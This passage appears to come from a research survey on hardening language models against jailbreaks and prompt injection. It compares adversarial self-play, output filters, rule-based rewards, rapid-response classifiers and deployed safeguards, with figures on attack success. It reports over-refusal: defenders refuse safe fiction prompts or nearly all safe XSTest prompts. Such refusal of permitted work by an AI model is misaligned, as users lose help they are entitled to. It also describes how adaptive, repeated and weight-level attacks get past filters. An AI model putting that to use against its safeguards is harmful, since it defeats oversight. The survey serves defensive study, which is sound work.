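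Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen2.5-14B and the same additional supervised training. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with the fixed attacks. Self-play brought no gain on DAN, a collection of handwritten role-play jailbreaks, where the rates were 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% with the fixed attacks. Both comparisons used fixed test prompts. Running a new search for attacks against each defender would be more informative, because training against a live attacker is meant to help against attacks nobody has collected yet.

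The size of the attacker also mattered. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the attack success rate against the defender on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points on the harmful requests.

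Attackers can also be too weak for the defender to learn much. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start from scratch, the defender soon wins almost every round, because deflecting poor attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Training the attacker first lowered the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 32.1% to 21.8%, although the results without this step varied widely between runs.

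An attacker can have a high success rate while using only a few kinds of attack. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and two techniques meant to keep its output varied didn't fully prevent this. After training with the larger attacker, the defender's attack success rate on DAN was still 24.0%, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that it stayed this high because the range of attacks in training was narrow.

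Training against a defender that keeps changing may stop the attacker from relying on one tactic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. CHASE also suggests that the range of training attacks matters. The same defender training reduced the average StrongREJECT score by 43.2% with CHASE's attacks, but by 28.6% with attacks from PAIR.

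A defender can also overfit to the judge that scores its answers. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and defenders, therefore uses different judge models for training and for the final evaluation. AdvGRPO also used different judges, but its comparison with AdvGame can't show which defender is safer because it relies on AdvGame's published scores, which came from another judge.

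The most direct test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their strongest attacker against GPT-4.1, where it succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests within five turns. Their results don't include a new attacker trained against the finished AdvGRPO defender.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

An attacker often disguises harmful requests as harmless ones, so the defender may learn to refuse harmless requests that look similar. CHASE's attacker discovered fictional framings, and its defender then answered only 8% of XSTest's safe questions about contexts such as games and fiction, and 44.4% of all 250 safe prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals as a trade-off for blocking a very common kind of jailbreak. That trade-off might suit a banking assistant, but it is unlikely to suit one that helps people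 write novels.

The same defender refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, the dataset that supplied the harmless examples for its training, so a developer who tested only on Alpaca would have missed the problem. The defender's MT-Bench score also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss on reasoning tasks.

R2D2 learned to react to the grammar of a request. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, it refused a command to tell a story but complied with a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. It answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests written in the style of HarmBench.

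Liu and colleagues found that LAT reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts answered by Llama-3.1-8B from 92.4% to 0.4%, and by Qwen2.5-7B from 94.8% to 55.2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.8% that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and harmless requests, and differences in the training set-up may also have contributed to the gap.

Training against a live attacker need not cause over-refusal, because the game includes harmless requests and penalises a defender that refuses everything. AdvGame's Qwen model still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, but its Llama model answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%.

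Preserving a model's general helpfulness can also make it less safe. Self-play alone cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding supervised training on ordinary answers brought the win rate back up to 38.1% but raised the attack success rate to 37.2%.

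### Higher costs or fewer possible attacks?

A lower ASR at a fixed number of attempts could mean that successful attacks take longer to find, or that some requests have become impossible to jailbreak. Suppose training cuts the chance that one attempt succeeds from 5% to 0.5%, and attempts are independent. With 20 attempts, the ASR falls from 64% to about 10%. With 500 attempts against the trained model, it reaches 92%. Testing each attack at only one limit on attempts can't distinguish this slowdown from a defence that has made most requests impossible to jailbreak.

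One of Xhonneux and colleagues' checks comes closer to measuring the worst case when an attacker has the weights. They removed the limit on how far an attack could move the embeddings of their CAT and CAPO models, and the attacker's loss fell to zero for every model, including the version of Phi-3-mini that had resisted all the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can use this unlimited attack.

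A person who can only type has no such shortcut, and the training may have made some requests impossible to jailbreak with text alone. Running the attack with several much larger budgets would show whether its success rate levels off or keeps climbing, although a plateau could mean only that this attack can't find the prompts that would work.

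## What do deployed models add to preference training?

A company that runs its own model can train the weights and also check prompts and answers, and it can change those checks when a new attack appears. A user of a commercial service has to get past the checks, but someone who downloads an open model can leave them out. By late 2026, leading models resisted most simple attacks, but persistent adaptive attackers still succeeded in some settings. In November, Anthropic held back new models because it considered its filters too weak.

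### Output filters

The simplest check is a program that reads each finished answer and replaces an unwanted one with a refusal. For the "purple" ban, the program searches for the two forbidden spellings, which takes almost no time. The search works the same way whatever the prompt, so the chance of showing either spelling is zero even for the worst prompt.

Kim and colleagues used a toxicity filter that cut DecodingTrust scores to zero without changing any of the five models' scores on SQuAD, which ranged from 42.8% for Zephyr to 88.7% for GPT-3.5. But SQuAD is an easy test of a toxicity filter, because answers to reading-comprehension questions are rarely abusive. The filter would be more likely to block an answer to a historian who asks for quotations from propaganda.

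A filter also applies any mistakes in its definition of unwanted output. The HarmBench classifier rejected nearly two-thirds of Llama-2-chat's SQuAD answers, which left a score of 16.8%. Rejecting the same share at random would have left about 18.5%, so the classifier was no better than chance at sparing correct answers. HarmBench's developers built it to judge answers to harmful requests, and reading-comprehension answers may have been too different from those.

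Harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognise get through every time, and an attacker can search for them. Nasr and colleagues broke all four of the detectors they attacked. A filter behind a trained model still helps, but how much depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks. If the model complies with 10% of attacks and the filter misses 10% of harmful answers, 1% of attacks succeed when these failures are unrelated, but 10% succeed when the attacks that work on the model also produce the answers that the filter misses.

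A filter that checks whole answers also can't run until the model has written the last token. At 50 tokens a second, the user waits 20 seconds to see any of a 1,000-token answer, whereas a service that streams text shows the first words almost at once. Redrawing rejected answers adds to the delay. With the HarmBench classifier on SQuAD, a system would need an average of 2.8 draws per answer if every draw had the same chance of passing, and in practice some questions might never get an answer that passes.

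Kim and colleagues suggest combining the filter with fine-tuning, because a model that rarely writes unwanted answers rarely triggers a redraw. Developers can also check the text while the model is writing it, but the filter then has to classify unfinished answers. Checking only the prompt avoids most of the delay, but the filter then has to predict how the model will respond.

### Training on written rules

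Developers have also changed the training itself to teach models more about what makes an output unwanted, because a preference pair shows which of two answers is better but not why.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which the company published in 2024, put the reasons into the reward. Developers break their policy into short statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology, lectures the user or gives instructions for a crime. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the training reward is

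$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The first term is an ordinary reward model's score for helpfulness, and the weights $w_i$ can be positive or negative. PPO then trains the model on the total. If the model lectures people too much, developers can change a weight instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. In a test that did not include an adaptive attacker, OpenAI reported a score of 97.1 with these rewards and 91.7 with human feedback. The score is high only if the model avoids both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

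In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which it had used for its reasoning model o1:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and writes out how the policy applies before it answers.
2. A judge model discards the poor examples.
3. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the rules by itself.
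4. Reinforcement learning then rewards final answers that a judge rates highly with the policy in front of it. The judge doesn't see the written reasoning, so the training doesn't directly reward reasoning that merely looks good.

Training a model to reason about a written policy should reduce the ambiguity of preference data, where the same pairs can fit several rules. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. However, a model could learn to recite a policy without depending on it. When Hu and colleagues tried to make their own reasoning-trained model skip its reasoning, it stayed about as safe as before.

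Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards answers to risky questions for both helpfulness and safety. Suppose a judge marks each from 0 to 1 and the reward is their product. A complete but dangerous answer might get $1\times0=0$ and a bare refusal $0.1\times1=0.1$. General advice without the dangerous details might get $0.6\times1=0.6$, so training favours it. According to OpenAI, the remaining unsafe answers were also less severe than those after refusal training. A lower refusal rate no longer means that such a model has become less safe, so testers have to judge the content of its answers.

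All these methods use a model as the judge, so its errors become part of the training. They still average the reward over the training prompts, which is one reason developers keep changing their filters after release.

### Blocking a new attack after seeing it once

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accept that attackers will get through and ask how quickly a developer can react. They simulated a company that sees one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, including encoded requests, gradual conversations and prompts rewritten by another model. Their best method has four steps:

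1. Llama-3.1-70B imitates each observed jailbreak in 1,000 attempts, aimed at various other harmful goals.
2. The developers mix these imitations with ordinary user prompts.
3. They fine-tune an input filter, Llama Guard 2, to tell the two apart.
4. They set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

They placed this filter in front of GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested it with new examples of the six kinds of attack. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on average. They also tested an unseen variant of each attack, such as one with a different encoding, and the success rate on these fell by 93.6%.

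Another method had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. It did well on familiar attacks, with more than a 15-fold reduction, but considerably worse on the modified ones. Generating more imitations per example greatly improved the best method, while using a more capable model to write them generally brought modest gains.

The best filter caused only a small rise in refusals of harmless prompts. This result may make the filter look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues note that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so part of the benefit could come from adapting to that source.

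The factor of 15 doesn't measure protection against an adaptive attacker, because the researchers chose the modifications in advance and nobody searched for weaknesses in the updated filter. Even a 15-fold reduction can leave a usable attack. If a jailbreak used to work half the time, it would now work 3.3% of the time, and an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

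Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful answers after sending them, for instance with checks too slow to run during a conversation. That may be enough to stop a scam that needs thousands of answers, but it would help much less if a single answer could do serious damage before the developer found it.

Anthropic used a similar approach in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for one known technique with the classifier on, which corresponds to the familiar attacks in Peng and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't show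 how well the classifier would block a technique designed to avoid it.

### One model with two sets of filters

Fable 5 also shows how much a developer can leave to the filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but if its safeguards detected a request on certain topics, such as some kinds of cybersecurity work, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed and initially went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

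Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions in September and the 5.2 versions, which it released on 9 November. Both names refer to the same underlying model, so any difference in how they respond on these topics comes from the safeguards around it. Testing Fable's answers therefore tests the whole system and shows little about how well the model itself would refuse.

Handing a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, but a user with a harmless request still loses the stronger model's answer. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Even when a filter rarely triggers, most of its triggers can be mistakes. If it triggered in 4% of sessions and only 0.1% of sessions were malicious, at least 97.5% of the sessions it interrupted would be innocent.

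Anthropic has since moved the threshold in both directions:

- In August, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filters still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.
- On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 announced a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. The classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.
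- On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a temporarily wider margin for that model too, while the company worked on the false alarms.

Both system cards state that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is somewhat reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how hard people looked and how Anthropic defines "critical". Less severe jailbreaks may well exist.

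Opus 5.5 also shows that a newer model doesn't always refuse more often. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. It also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often, so part of the change could be a general shift towards helping. In ordinary conversations, it gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. Over several turns, its safety results improved for biological weapons but got worse for surveillance and influence operations.

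Anthropic found that the standing safety instructions on claude.ai improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with access through the programming interface without them. A company that builds its own product on the model may therefore not get the same level of safety.

### Jailbreak tests in 2026

Outside testers have found the same pattern in these models as in the published defences. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. All three models resisted most attacks, and static attacks that disguise the wording of a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt after each failure.

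The testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts. If they tried every request on every model, they averaged at least eight attempts per request. The filters were presumably on for the two Fable models, since the public can use Fable only with its safeguards. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified it as one. This should remove many false positives, but the panel reviewed only attempts that a first check had marked as successes, so it couldn't recover any that the check had missed.

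OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra excludes the effect of the system's classifiers, so we can't use it to judge whether the complete system is safer or less safe than Fable.

Government testers have measured the attacker's effort instead. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work for a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. However, the time its experts needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The experts adapted their attacks to the safeguards and were limited by time rather than by number of attempts. The result predates the 2026 models, but it shows that a defence can improve a great deal while the worst-case attack success rate stays at 100%.

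### Prompt injection tests in 2026

For prompt injections, developers have published more detailed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports success rates against adaptive attackers by number of attempts, with and without additional safeguards. The table combines VentureBeat's summary of the Opus 4.6 figures with Kurakin and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all for adaptive attacks.

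| Model and setting | Attempts | Filters | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated agent tasks | 150 | Off | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated agent tasks | 320 | Off | 34% |

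Attackers had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, but they usually succeeded in the end when it operated a graphical interface. A model's resistance to prompt injection therefore varies with the environment it works in. A company that bought the model for coding and then let it use a browser or desktop couldn't rely on the coding result.

The filters lowered the 200-attempt figure by only about a quarter. That figure is more relevant to attackers who can rehearse on their own copy of the product, and the one-attempt figure is more relevant to those who can't.

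The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how attack success grew with the number of attempts for an older model, using a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The much lower 63% suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break while others took only a few attempts. Knowing what the resistant scenarios have in common might be more useful to a developer than the average success rate.

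Opus 5 followed in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on it succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% for the same attacker and similar tasks. How much a zero means also depends heavily on the number of attempts per scenario, as the Opus 4.6 results show.

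In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The improvement looks real, but we can't compare these figures with Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten attempts, because the tests differ. If the 15 attempts came from a prepared set of attacks, new attacks written for Opus 5 might also succeed more than 2.0% of the time. Opus 5.5 matched or improved on Opus 5 in every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported.

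Anthropic has also added outside red teams and a live bug bounty to its automated tests of prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues found that old competition entries rarely work on recent models. A bounty pays people for new attacks, so it tests for overfitting better than those entries do. The bounty can still miss attacks that are worth more to a criminal than the reward.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

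On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which delayed some launches. He wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

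The same essay announced a separate delay, which some news coverage merged with the release pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explained that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal. That delay could end in January, while the release pause holds back a finished model until its filters improve.

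The pause came three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, but the filters hadn't necessarily become worse. A harmful answer that the filters miss does more damage when it comes from a more capable model, so an error rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The pause is also evidence that Anthropic doesn't consider trained refusals sufficient for its most capable models, because otherwise weak classifiers would not be a reason to hold those models back.

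Outsiders may be able to check such judgements more closely in future. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture similar access to its models to what its own employees have. These evaluators could attack a system with full knowledge of its filters, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, and compare the results with the filters on and off.
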